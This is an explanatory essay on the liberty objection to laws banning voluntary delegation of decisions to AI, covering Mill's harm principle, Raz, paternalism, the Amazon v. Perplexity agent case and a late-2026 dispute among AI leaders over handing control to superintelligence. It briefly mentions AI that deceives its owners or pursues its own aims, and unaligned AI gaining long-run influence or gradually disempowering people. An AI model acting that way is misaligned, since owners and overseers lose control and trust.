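# The liberty objection to banning voluntary delegation to AI

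## What a ban on delegating decisions to AI would forbid

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system authority to settle a matter without a human deciding each case. An investor does this when she lets software trade on her account, and so does a shop that lets a chatbot grant refunds. Some people propose laws requiring humans to keep making certain decisions, even where the person or firm concerned would rather hand them over. According to the liberty objection, such laws treat adults as unable to run their own affairs, or override agreements that wrong nobody.

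The liberty objection is strongest when the AI is loyal, meaning that it does what its owner asks, as the owner meant it, so that is the case considered here. If AI systems deceived their owners or pursued their own aims, a legislator could defend a ban as ordinary protection against a dangerous product, and liberty would have little bearing on the question.

### Degrees of delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority that brings responsibility and accountability with it. It sorts cases along several scales, including how much autonomy the AI has, how closely someone monitors it, and how reversible the results are. A coarser scale of four degrees is enough for legal purposes, and a person's savings can illustrate all four.

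The mildest degree is advice, where the AI recommends moving money from bonds into shares and the saver either does it herself or doesn't. The next is action after approval, where the AI prepares the order and carries it out once she agrees. A human decides every case under both arrangements, so neither is delegation in the strict sense, although someone who clicks "yes" to two hundred orders a day without reading them is making decisions in little more than form. With standing authority, the saver authorises a whole class of future decisions through an instruction such as "manage my savings and keep the risk low", and the AI acts on that authority until she withdraws it. The most extreme degree is a transfer she cannot take back, because she has signed away the power to withdraw or can no longer use it in practice.

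Whether a decision can be reversed is a separate question from whether a delegation can be revoked. Tomašev and colleagues rate tasks by reversibility, giving a financial trade and a sent email as examples with effects that nobody can undo, and a drafted email as one that can be deleted. A saver may be free, in law and in practice, to end her delegation to an AI at any time, even though the AI has already made an irreversible trade. She could also bind herself for life to an AI that makes only small, correctable choices. A legislator may have reason to worry about either case, but the remedies differ. Limiting the size of trades helps with the first and does nothing about the second.

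The same paper describes fully autonomous agents, which pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. It notes that people would have to trust such agents with moral decisions, and that we may never choose to allow this.

### Three cases

A retired woman gives an AI standing authority to move her savings between funds, choose and order her groceries, and book or cancel her medical appointments. She finds these tasks tedious and thinks, perhaps correctly, that the AI handles them better than she did. Most of the direct effects fall on her, so her decision is about as close to purely self-regarding as real decisions get.

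The owners of a furniture firm with 40 employees all agree to let an AI set prices, hire staff and buy timber and fittings without human approval. But their decision also affects job applicants, suppliers, customers and competing workshops, none of whom took part in it.

A voter wants an AI to choose how she votes and to cast the ballot for her. She says it knows her values well and will read the manifestos she never finishes. In this case the direct effects fall on everyone the election will govern. A ban could stop the AI from casting her ballot, but it could do little about the AI choosing her vote, since a voter who asks an AI for a name and then marks the paper herself has only taken advice, and the secret ballot hides even that.

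### Three kinds of law

Laws that "keep humans in the loop" differ greatly in how they affect liberty. A ban on delegation forbids a person or firm to hand a decision over to an AI, or forbids companies to sell the tools for doing so. A right to a human decision lets the people affected by a decision demand that a human make or review it, as some data-protection laws already allow. A state may also do neither and only refuse to give legal effect to what an AI decides, in which case delegating is not an offence, but the resulting contract does not bind or the vote does not count.

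| | Ban on delegating | Right to a human decision | No legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired woman | She must approve each trade, menu and appointment | Adds little, since the decisions affect mainly her | Her bank can ignore orders that only the AI gave |
| Furniture firm | A human must approve each price, hire and purchase | An unsuccessful applicant can ask for a person to look again | A supplier cannot enforce an order that only the AI placed |
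| Voter | She must cast her ballot herself | Hard to apply, since nobody can demand review of a secret vote | Officials do not count a ballot that the AI cast |

The ban and the right to a human decision are both human-involvement mandates, meaning legal rules that a human must make, approve or be able to review a decision. They differ in whether the people involved can waive them. An applicant who does not care whether a person or a machine read her letter can leave her right unused, and the firm's AI can then hire her without human involvement. A ban would still require a human even if the firm's owners, the applicant and the AI's maker all agreed that they did not want one.

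That is why the liberty objection applies mainly to the ban. A right to a human decision protects somebody other than the delegator and leaves the delegator free to delegate. Refusing legal effect may be milder still, because the state only withholds its help, but that depends on how much the activity needs that help. A firm that buys timber by contract relies on courts to enforce its orders. If orders placed by AI are unenforceable, the firm can hardly delegate its buying at all, and its owners could fairly call the rule effectively a ban. The retired woman would barely notice the rule, because her diet involves few legal acts beyond paying the grocer.

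### The harm principle and the presumption of liberty

The objection draws on the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that others may use power over an adult against her will only to prevent harm to other people. They may warn her, argue with her or plead with her for her own physical or moral good, but they may not compel her. Harm to others is necessary to justify a law but not sufficient, because the law could still do more damage than the harm.

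The presumption of liberty places the burden of argument on whoever wants to stop a person from acting. Under this presumption, there should be no ban if the arguments for and against it are equally strong. So the retired woman does not have to prove that her AI manages money better than she does. A legislator who wants to forbid the arrangement has to show what is wrong with it and, on Mill's view, that it harms someone other than her.

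### Why anyone would ban delegation to a loyal AI

The main reason starts with people who want to keep deciding for themselves. For example, the owner of a workshop across town from the furniture firm might insist on approving every price. If she changes 200 prices a day and spends two minutes on each, the work takes 400 minutes, most of a working day. Her prices still don't change overnight, while the furniture firm's AI keeps adjusting that firm's prices. The competitive penalty is what a person or firm loses to rivals by keeping humans involved in decisions that the rivals hand to AI.

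The penalty tends to grow as AI improves, because the AI makes more decisions an hour while the owner reads no faster. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the same bottleneck in terms of span of control, which in organisational studies means the number of subordinates one manager can handle. They ask how many AI agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. But they also note that where mistakes have very serious consequences, close monitoring may make delegating to AI more expensive than having a human do the job, so a firm that keeps humans in such jobs loses nothing.

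A rule binding every furniture maker would remove the workshop owner's penalty, since no competitor under the same law could gain by skipping the approvals, though a foreign firm still could. Supporters of a ban can therefore claim that they too are defending a choice, the choice to stay involved without going out of business. This claim is much stronger against the furniture firm than in the other two cases. The retired woman competes with nobody over her diet, so anyone who would stop her needs a different reason, most likely her own good, which Mill rules out. The voter takes no customers from anyone, so the case against her has to rest on the purpose of voting.

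People can also lose influence over the future in general through competition. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes an assumption under which they would not. For any strategy an unaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans is assumed to have an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is roughly influence that, like money, they can later use for whatever they like. If the assumption is true, people with capable AI on their side can copy what works and keep the share of influence they started with.

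The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose that in certain symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then make any opening move and afterwards follow that strategy as though she were second. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The world is not a symmetric game, so the analogy is loose. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, suggested in the comments that the "assumption" would be better understood as a goal that people would have to work to achieve.

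A wish to decide in person is one way in which it can fail. The assumption is about strategies that people could follow, and the workshop owner has an AI capable of following one. She prefers not to let it. Say that her way of working makes her resources grow three percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's. If she starts with a small share $s_0$ of the total, then after $t$ years she has about

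$$s(t) = s_0\,e^{-0.03t},$$

which is 55% of her original share after twenty years. She has not been robbed, and she may be richer than she was. She simply counts for less. Christiano mentions people who opt out of competition, and so leave unaligned AIs a larger share of influence, though he worries more about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Among people with loyal AIs the same arithmetic would shift influence from those who keep deciding to those who delegate.

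Dai saw a basic tension between an owner making her own decisions and keeping her share, because an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will carry out her mistakes too and will be outcompeted by one that plans without such deference. Christiano answered that he meant a broader instruction than "start a car company", closer to "make me money" while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. Under such an instruction, the owner stays in charge of the whole and delegates the details, which is standing authority. An objector to a ban can reply that ordinary people keep their influence by delegating, so a ban would take away their means of keeping it, especially against anyone the ban fails to bind. A supporter can answer that the workshop owner now has to choose between her share and her way of running her business, a choice she never asked for.

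### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued over a related question, whether humanity should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published in Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that support for doing so was common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. The reasoning resembles the argument about self-driving cars that once an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than a person would, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational or even unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human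 control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei had favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake, once society has had time to adapt. But elsewhere he had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

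Executives at rival companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026). Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), his colleague Dean Ball had given a name to the expectation that AI will take over running society.

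Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting an AI complete a particular task from beginning to end. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as finding more autonomy for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this kind, because it would save lives. He would accept limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pauses in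 some deployments where jobs disappear too quickly. He also said, in a remark relevant to the workshop owner, that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding of what matters and their hold on it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026).

He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. The two camps may disagree less than it seemed, since Castro points out that Altman, too, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

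Amodei's distinction fits the three cases only roughly. The retired woman hands over a set of tasks. The voter's arrangement comes close to governing, since a ballot is a small share in choosing a government, and one AI product voting for millions of people would hold a large share. The furniture firm falls between the two, because setting a price is a task, but an AI that hires people and sets their pay has some authority over their lives. Many handovers of mere tasks might also add up to a loss of collective control, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

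On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is used for good and stays out of the wrong hands. On the same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,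 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI laboratories, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

None of these statements by itself proposes to ban private delegation. Wang and Altman object to handing society over to AI, and OpenAI's limits would apply to what laboratories build. Burnham's guardrails concern developers and governments, and the first is compatible with standing authority. A retired woman who can see what her AI has done with her savings, and can dismiss it at any time, can tell when it is going wrong and step in. She would fail that standard only if she could no longer take the authority back.

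## The argument for a freedom to delegate

A law making the retired woman approve every trade and every menu would need a justification, and according to the liberty objection there isn't one. The objection has five premises:

1. Adults are entitled to settle matters that are theirs.
2. That entitlement covers how to decide such a matter, and who decides it.
3. Using one's own AI is a way of exercising it.
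4. Informed, voluntary delegation wrongs no one.
5. The state may restrict only what wrongs others.

The conclusion is that a ban on informed, voluntary delegation to one's own AI is wrongful.

The conclusion follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. The other three are meant to explain why premise 4 is true. If the woman has the right to decide who plans her meals, then she violates nobody else's claim by letting an AI do it. These three premises also still give the conclusion some support if premise 5 is too strict, because even a state that may sometimes forbid harmless acts needs a better reason to forbid those that people are entitled to perform.

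"Wrongs" is narrower than "harms". A workshop that loses a customer to a cheaper rival is harmed but not wronged, because the rival took nothing that belonged to the workshop. Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that society gives disappointed competitors no right to be spared such losses unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

The main replies to the objection attack different premises:

| Reply | Premise attacked | What the critic says |
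|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | 5 | The state may sometimes protect people from their own choices |
| Irrevocable delegation | 2 | Choosing who decides does not include giving that choice away for good |
| Limits on freedom of contract | 1 | A firm is not an adult with a life of its own to run |
| Collective action | 5 | The law may also carry out a wish that people share but cannot fulfil separately |
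| Coercion | 4 | Someone who delegates only to keep up with rivals does not do so voluntarily |
| Democratic self-government | 1 | Public decisions belong to all citizens, so no one of them may settle how to make them |

### Deciding who decides

Premise 2 is the least familiar of the five, but people rely on it all the time, such as when they ask a waiter to choose the wine or hand their tax return to an accountant. If adults could settle their affairs only by deliberating in person, they would need special permission to do either. The law is mostly consistent with the premise. Under English law, the retired woman can appoint an attorney to run her bank account and sell her house, but not to marry on her behalf or make her will. Anyone who wants to add buying groceries to these exceptions has to explain what it has in common with marrying or making a will.

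In *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), the legal scholar Sunstein and the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit explain why sensible people often avoid making decisions. They define a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them less burdensome. Delegation is one of the eight strategies they list. Others are following a rule, keeping to a routine, taking small reversible steps, and "picking", which means choosing without reasons, as busy shoppers do among toothpastes.

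On their account, rational people try to minimise the sum of two costs: the cost of reaching decisions and the cost of the errors in them. Reaching a decision can cost time and money, but also anxiety, boredom or guilt. Applied to AI, this means that a person does well to delegate when

$$D_{\text{AI}} + E_{\text{AI}} < D_{\text{self}} + E_{\text{self}},$$

where $D$ is what deciding costs her (including, in the AI's case, the effort of instructing and checking it) and $E$ is the expected cost of mistakes.

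Suppose the retired woman spends three hours a week planning meals and ordering food, and throws away £5 worth that she misjudged. The AI wastes £8 worth but takes up only ten minutes of her time. She loses an extra £3 a week and gains two hours and fifty minutes, so delegating is worthwhile if she values an hour at more than about £1.06. This holds even if she knows that the AI shops worse than she does.

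Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit classify delegation as "Low-High" because it requires little thought in advance and a lot at the moment of choice, though from someone else. That burden is a real drawback when the delegate is a person, such as a tired spouse. It largely disappears when the delegate is software, which may be why people will delegate to AI many small decisions that they would be embarrassed to ask a friend to make.

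The list of strategies also shows how little a ban could achieve. A law against delegating menus cannot stop the woman from picking dishes at random or routinely pressing "approve" without reading. She would lose one way to avoid thinking about the menu but keep several others, some of which lead to worse dinners.

This shows that choosing how to decide is itself a decision. It calls for judgment about her own time, nerves and competence, and nobody else knows how much choosing food bores her. It doesn't establish an entitlement yet, since the law forbids some sensible things and allows many foolish ones. But if premise 1 protects her choice of what to eat because that choice is part of running her own life, then it seems to protect her choice to stop thinking about food as well.

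A critic can correctly object that some rights do not include the freedom to give them up, but premise 2 requires only the freedom to delegate a choice in a way that can be reversed. A woman who tells an AI to plan her meals until further notice still has her right to choose them, since she can take the job back tomorrow.

### Raz's two conditions

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit acknowledge that the cost calculation omits the importance people often place on facing a decision themselves, even when another strategy would turn out better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz included this idea in his service conception of authority, which he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised in an essay twenty years later. On this view, an authority's role is to help people act on reasons they already have.

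Raz gave two conditions for deferring. Under the normal justification thesis, a person normally has reason to accept someone's directives as binding if she would then comply better with the reasons that apply to her than if she tried to follow those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Raz had in mind governments and others who give orders, whereas the woman's AI acts in her name without giving her orders. But she faces the same question of whether to substitute another judgment for her own.

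Her reasons for managing her savings as she does are that she needs an income, dislikes risk and wants to leave something to her niece. If the AI serves these aims better than she did, the arrangement passes the normal justification thesis. It probably passes the independence condition too, because few people think a bond fund is worth more because they chose it themselves. The groceries are less clear. If the AI wastes £3 more food a week than she did, it serves her reasons for shopping well less effectively. The arrangement then passes only if her reasons for spending the afternoon elsewhere also count, which they should, since they are hers too.

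Managing medical appointments includes both tasks that only need to be done correctly, such as finding a free slot on Thursday, and decisions that people may want to make themselves. Cancelling an appointment can amount to declining treatment, and many people would want to decide for themselves whether to go through another round of chemotherapy, even if a machine could correctly predict which choice they would later regret less. She may not have noticed that her instruction to "handle my appointments" covers both.

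The independence condition is therefore also the source of the best argument against delegation. Most complaints about AI decisions concern mistakes or disloyalty, so they weaken as the systems improve. This argument applies even to an AI that always chooses correctly, because if part of the value of choosing a friend or forgiving a brother lies in doing it oneself, a person who delegates the decision loses that part.

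This argument is not enough to justify a ban, though. People differ in which decisions are worth making themselves, and planning a menu may be a chore for one retired woman and the best part of another's week. Compulsion also tends to defeat its own purpose, because someone who clicks "approve" only to comply with a law hasn't made the dinner any more her own. Raz did not strictly follow Mill, since he thought governments should promote valuable and autonomous lives. But he opposed using the criminal law against people who harm nobody, because coercion invades the autonomy it is meant to protect. A state that took his view might pay for cookery classes, but it would not prosecute people for skipping them.

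Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons behind it, rather than be added as one more reason. This counts against a softer law that would let the AI propose anything but require the person delegating to reconsider each proposal. If she does reconsider each one, she will make the same decisions as before, with the same mistakes.

### What people pay to keep control

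Many people care about deciding for themselves, and economists have measured the value of this in money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran a laboratory game with two roles. The principal started with the right to choose between two versions of a project and to set the effort put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. She could keep that right or pass it to the agent, who would then choose both the version and the effort and bear the cost. The two players could prefer different versions.

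The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over control, without knowing what the agent would do. At that threshold, she should have been indifferent between the gamble she faced by keeping control and the one she faced by handing it over. Later in the experiment, she put a cash value on each gamble, presented as a plain lottery with no agent and no right to decide.

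A principal who cared only about money would have valued the lottery from delegating and the lottery from keeping control equally. On average, people valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more highly. A principal whose control lottery was worth 60 points to her therefore typically delegated only when the alternative was worth about 70. A large majority of subjects placed some value on control beyond the money it brought.

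*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira 2024) reports later experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives for valuing control: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. People in both countries again valued control, but only self-reliance was a significant motive. This is a problem for anyone who expects loyal AI to remove the reluctance to delegate. An AI that never interferes with its owner satisfies her wish for independence, but if she wants to rely on herself, relying on a very good machine won't satisfy her.

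These results do little to support a ban, because an average is poor evidence about the people a ban would restrain, who by definition want to delegate. People who prize control can keep it without a law by not buying the product, at least where they have no competitors. In the retired woman's case, a ban would therefore impose the majority's taste on her without benefiting the majority.

The experiment arguably supports premise 2 as well. The principals were paying to keep a decision right that included the option of handing the decision over at a price they named. A ban on delegation takes this option away from everyone, including people who would seldom use it. It makes deciding a duty, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone wants that.

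### If the AI knows her better than she does

Mill defends liberty partly on the ground that each adult knows her own circumstances and feelings far better than any official could, so interference will usually go wrong. An AI with access to her bank statements, medical records and ten years of messages might know enough about her to defeat that argument.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose by making up for missing information and behavioural biases. The law might authorise or even require them. One aim is to reduce "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves, as when someone buys a cheap fridge that is expensive to run. Sunstein thinks these systems can raise welfare while respecting autonomy and dignity, because they can tailor their help to each person and people remain free to ignore it. He also warns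 that self-interested or badly informed people might use the engines to exploit the same biases, and wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues against this proposal. The institute, which promotes a philosophical approach to building AI, accepts that AI may come to know people's interests better than they do, but objects that Sunstein considers only half of Mill's argument. Sunstein himself had remarked that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". The romantic part is Mill's claim that perception, judgment and moral preference develop only through making choices, much as muscles develop through exercise. Someone who accepts a good recommendation for every important choice over ten years may be better off each time but end up unable to judge the recommendations.

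Cosmos Institute distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, the capacity to decide what to want by one's own judgment. AI might increase agency while eroding autonomy. The essay describes a ratchet in which the better the engine performs, the more reasonable it is to defer to it, but deferring gives a person less practice at deciding, which widens the engine's lead. Her standards may also drift until she wants whatever the engine recommends and mistakes this for self-knowledge.

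As evidence, the essay cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Those who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice problems and then 17% lower on an exam without it. The effect is large, but most of the loss disappeared when the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, so much depends on how the tool works. The students were also there to learn mathematics, whereas a woman of seventy who has planned dinners for fifty years may not be trying to improve, and may accept losing some of her skill in exchange for the help.

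If the AI knows more than she does, Mill's argument from knowledge is weaker against a state that wants to steer her choices, because an official who could consult the AI would have a better excuse for overruling her than Mill's officials had. But the argument is no weaker against a state that wants to stop her from delegating, since that state would be sending the decision back to the person who, by assumption, knows less. The AI's superior knowledge also gives her a stronger reason to delegate, because it is what Raz's normal justification thesis requires.

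A supporter of the ban therefore has to rely on Mill's argument about character, but Mill concluded from it that society should leave people room to choose and put up with their experiments. His harm principle rules out forcing people to choose just because choosing would improve their character. Sunstein has argued elsewhere that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic.

The critique also does not fully fit the case of a loyal AI. A Choice Engine steers a person towards what she would want if she were informed and unbiased, and someone has to define what that is. A loyal AI with standing authority takes an instruction from her, such as "keep the risk low", and works out the trades. She no longer makes judgments about funds, but she still sets the standard. The drift that Cosmos Institute fears could still happen, because over time she may come to think of "low" as whatever level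 of risk the AI has been taking. If so, her consent in the tenth year is less informed than it was in the first, and premise 4 covers only informed delegation. Requiring her to restate her aims periodically would address that problem far more directly than banning the arrangement.

### Who would bear the cost of a ban

A ban on delegating to AI would leave delegation to humans legal. Someone rich enough for a private secretary and a wealth manager could still leave almost every decision to them. A nurse with two children and a night shift, who could never afford an assistant before AI, would have to approve each bill and booking herself.

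Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that modern life offers people more choices than they have the attention to handle, and that those who face them unaided risk becoming ineffective, especially alongside others who use AI. He also thinks that people who let AI frame their choices risk losing self-rule, and he would rather build systems that ask good questions than systems that steer. If he is right about both risks, a ban on voluntary delegation would protect people's self-rule but leave them more likely to become ineffective.

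The burden would be much heavier for some disabled people. Suppose a law requires thirty approvals a day. If each takes 20 seconds for a person with full use of her hands and eyes, she loses ten minutes a day. Someone who types with an eye-tracker, or who listens to a badly labelled web page through a screen reader, might need two minutes for each, or an hour a day. A person with chronic fatigue may have only a few good hours a day in which to do them. Some people have conditions that make planning difficult, and whether they can live alone could depend on being able to tell an AI once to "pay the rent and reorder my tablets".

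Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to give disabled people access to the support they may need in exercising their legal capacity. Whether an AI counts as such support is debatable, but the idea behind the article is close to premise 2, that a decision can still be a person's own when she relies on help to make it. Exempting disabled people from the ban would reduce the problem, but they would have to prove a disability before they could shop in the way that suits them.

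### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Those who claim a freedom to delegate today are mostly companies selling AI agents, along with some civil-liberties groups and the backers of "right-to-compute" laws in American states. Their best-known case involves Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can find and buy goods on a user's instructions. Amazon wants to keep the assistant out of its store. The block comes from a private company, not the state, but the courts have had to consider premise 3, that using one's own AI is a way of settling one's own affairs.

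In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that agents shopping for customers must operate transparently, so that a store can monitor them and restrict conduct that makes shopping there worse. Amazon sued days later. Perplexity replied by comparing agents to tools and hired workers. It wrote that large corporations cannot "stop you from owning wrenches" and that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (quoted in Storyboard18).

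If the assistant is like a wrench, whatever it does is the customer's own act, whereas if it is like hired labour, it is a representative acting for her, and shops do sometimes turn representatives away. According to *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), European law is closer to the wrench view, because it gives an AI agent no legal personality and treats it as a technical means of expressing its user's will. But the rules that decide when the agent's clicks bind the user come from the law on human representatives, so she is normally bound only within the authority she gave.

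In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, finding that it probably broke federal and state laws against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. Smith thought it unclear how far users would blame the assistant for poor shopping, since they had chosen to use it, and added that the order would "impair consumer choice".

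This is a legal version of premise 3, but it rests on narrow grounds. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the store, so it is only partly the user's own machine. The court left open whether, on other facts, a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself enters Amazon's computers. It said it was not setting a general rule for AI agents, and it expected the law to change as they improve. The comparison to a tool may well become less apt as users leave more decisions to the software, since a tool like a wrench doesn't exercise judgment.

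The case most resembled a state ban in its potential for criminal liability. The hacking law is primarily a criminal statute, and Smith noted that Amazon's reading could have made ordinary users liable for helping Perplexity to break it. Had Amazon won, a customer might have risked prosecution for sending her own software to shop for her. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading.

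MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. But the ruling expressly allows Amazon to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since relied on contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 and 21 September Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon blocked Muse with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

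The five premises limit what the state may forbid, so they give a customer little help when a private company like Amazon imposes a block of this kind. A shop that refuses to deal with software is exercising its own liberty, and the liberty objection contains no argument for forcing it to do otherwise. Boulos (2025) tries to supply one in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*. He argues that platforms now hold power over people's lives akin to a government's, so people need a legal right to reach their data, and the systems they depend on, with tools of their own choosing. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds AI agents and would gain from such a right. His argument also relies on state power to secure the freedom to delegate, so anyone who accepts it has moved some way from the premise that the state may restrict only what wrongs others.

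The newest lawsuit bears on the word "informed" in premise 4. On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* on a case about whether Comet's switch for controlling access to browsing history works. The claims are untested. But if a user switches that access off and the software keeps reading her history, she has not agreed to the delegation taking place, and the liberty objection gives the company no defence.

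## When a ban is paternalistic and when it is not

According to the liberty objection, a ban on delegation treats adults as unable to run their own affairs. Philosophers call this paternalism, and premise 5 rules it out by allowing the state to restrict only what wrongs others. But the wording of a ban does not settle whether it is paternalistic, because the same law can serve different purposes. A law requiring the retired woman to approve every trade is paternalistic if its only purpose is to save her from her own mistakes, but it may not be if it exists to protect somebody else.

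### Dworkin's three conditions

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that Z will make Y better off, keep her from becoming worse off, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

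A ban on delegating trades to an AI clearly meets the first condition. Refusing to give the AI's orders legal effect can meet it too, since Dworkin's examples include courts refusing to enforce gambling debts, which involves no criminal penalty.

The second condition covers any act done without a person's consent, not only acts against her will. A legislature can therefore be paternalistic towards a woman who has never heard of the law. But if she asks her bank to block any AI order above £1,000, the bank is not being paternalistic when it later blocks one, because she told it to.

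Most disputes concern the third condition, and particularly the word "only".

### One law, several reasons

Legislators rarely have just one reason for a law. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin gives the example of laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets. The obvious reason for these laws is to protect the rider, but the Supreme Court of Rhode Island upheld one on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin thought this reasoning "very dubious", but a helmet law justified that way would not be paternalistic, even with the same wording.

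Accounts of paternalism differ on which reason for a ban counts. On a motive account, it is the lawmaker's actual reason, while on a justification account, it is the best case anyone can make for the law. Dworkin has written definitions of both kinds. His 1972 essay refers to the reasons that justify an interference, and his encyclopedia entry refers to what the person interfering believes.

Both accounts have awkward results. The motive account is hard to apply to a parliament, whose several hundred members have no single motive, and it could class one of two identical bans in neighbouring countries as paternalistic and the other as not, because legislators gave different reasons in debate. The justification account makes it too easy for a legislature to avoid the charge of paternalism, since it could pass a ban out of contempt for pensioners' judgment and then pay an economist to find an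 effect on other people.

The liberty objection contains one complaint about a ban's motive and another about its justification. The complaint about motive is that a ban insults adults by treating them as incompetent. Premise 5 is about justification, because it makes the state's authority depend on whether someone else would be wronged, whatever the legislators' motives. A ban could therefore be insulting and still permissible under premise 5.

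To apply premise 5, one can strike out every reason that refers to the delegator's own good and see whether the remaining reasons are enough. Suppose a law forbids AI to trade in private savings accounts unless the saver approves each order. Supporters might give any of these reasons:

| Reason for the ban | Who benefits | Paternalistic? | What a supporter would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers will lose money | The saver | Yes | That savers do worse with AI than alone, and that this is the state's business |
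| Savers don't understand what they have authorised | The saver | Yes, but only softly if the ban ends once they understand | That a plain warning would not be enough |
| Savers will forget how to manage money | The same saver, later | Yes | That the skill fades, and that approving orders preserves it |
| Ruined savers will claim benefits | Taxpayers | No | That the cost is large, and that the same argument doesn't forbid half of ordinary life |
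| Savers' AI will hide gains from the tax office | Taxpayers | No | That delegating makes cheating more likely |

The first three reasons no longer apply. The fourth still does, but it would equally support a law against skiing or putting one's savings into a single company. That leaves the fifth, and whether it holds is a question of fact.

The furniture firm is different because hardly anyone would stop its owners from delegating for the owners' own sake. Setting aside the paternalistic reasons for a ban therefore changes almost nothing, since the reasons concerning job applicants and customers remain. The owners can object to a ban on other grounds, but the charge of paternalism applies mostly to the retired woman's case. Dworkin also does not count a law as paternalistic if it gives effect to a wish that people share but can fulfil only by acting together. Supporters would apply this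 exclusion to the rival workshop owner who wants to keep setting her own prices.

### Soft and hard paternalism

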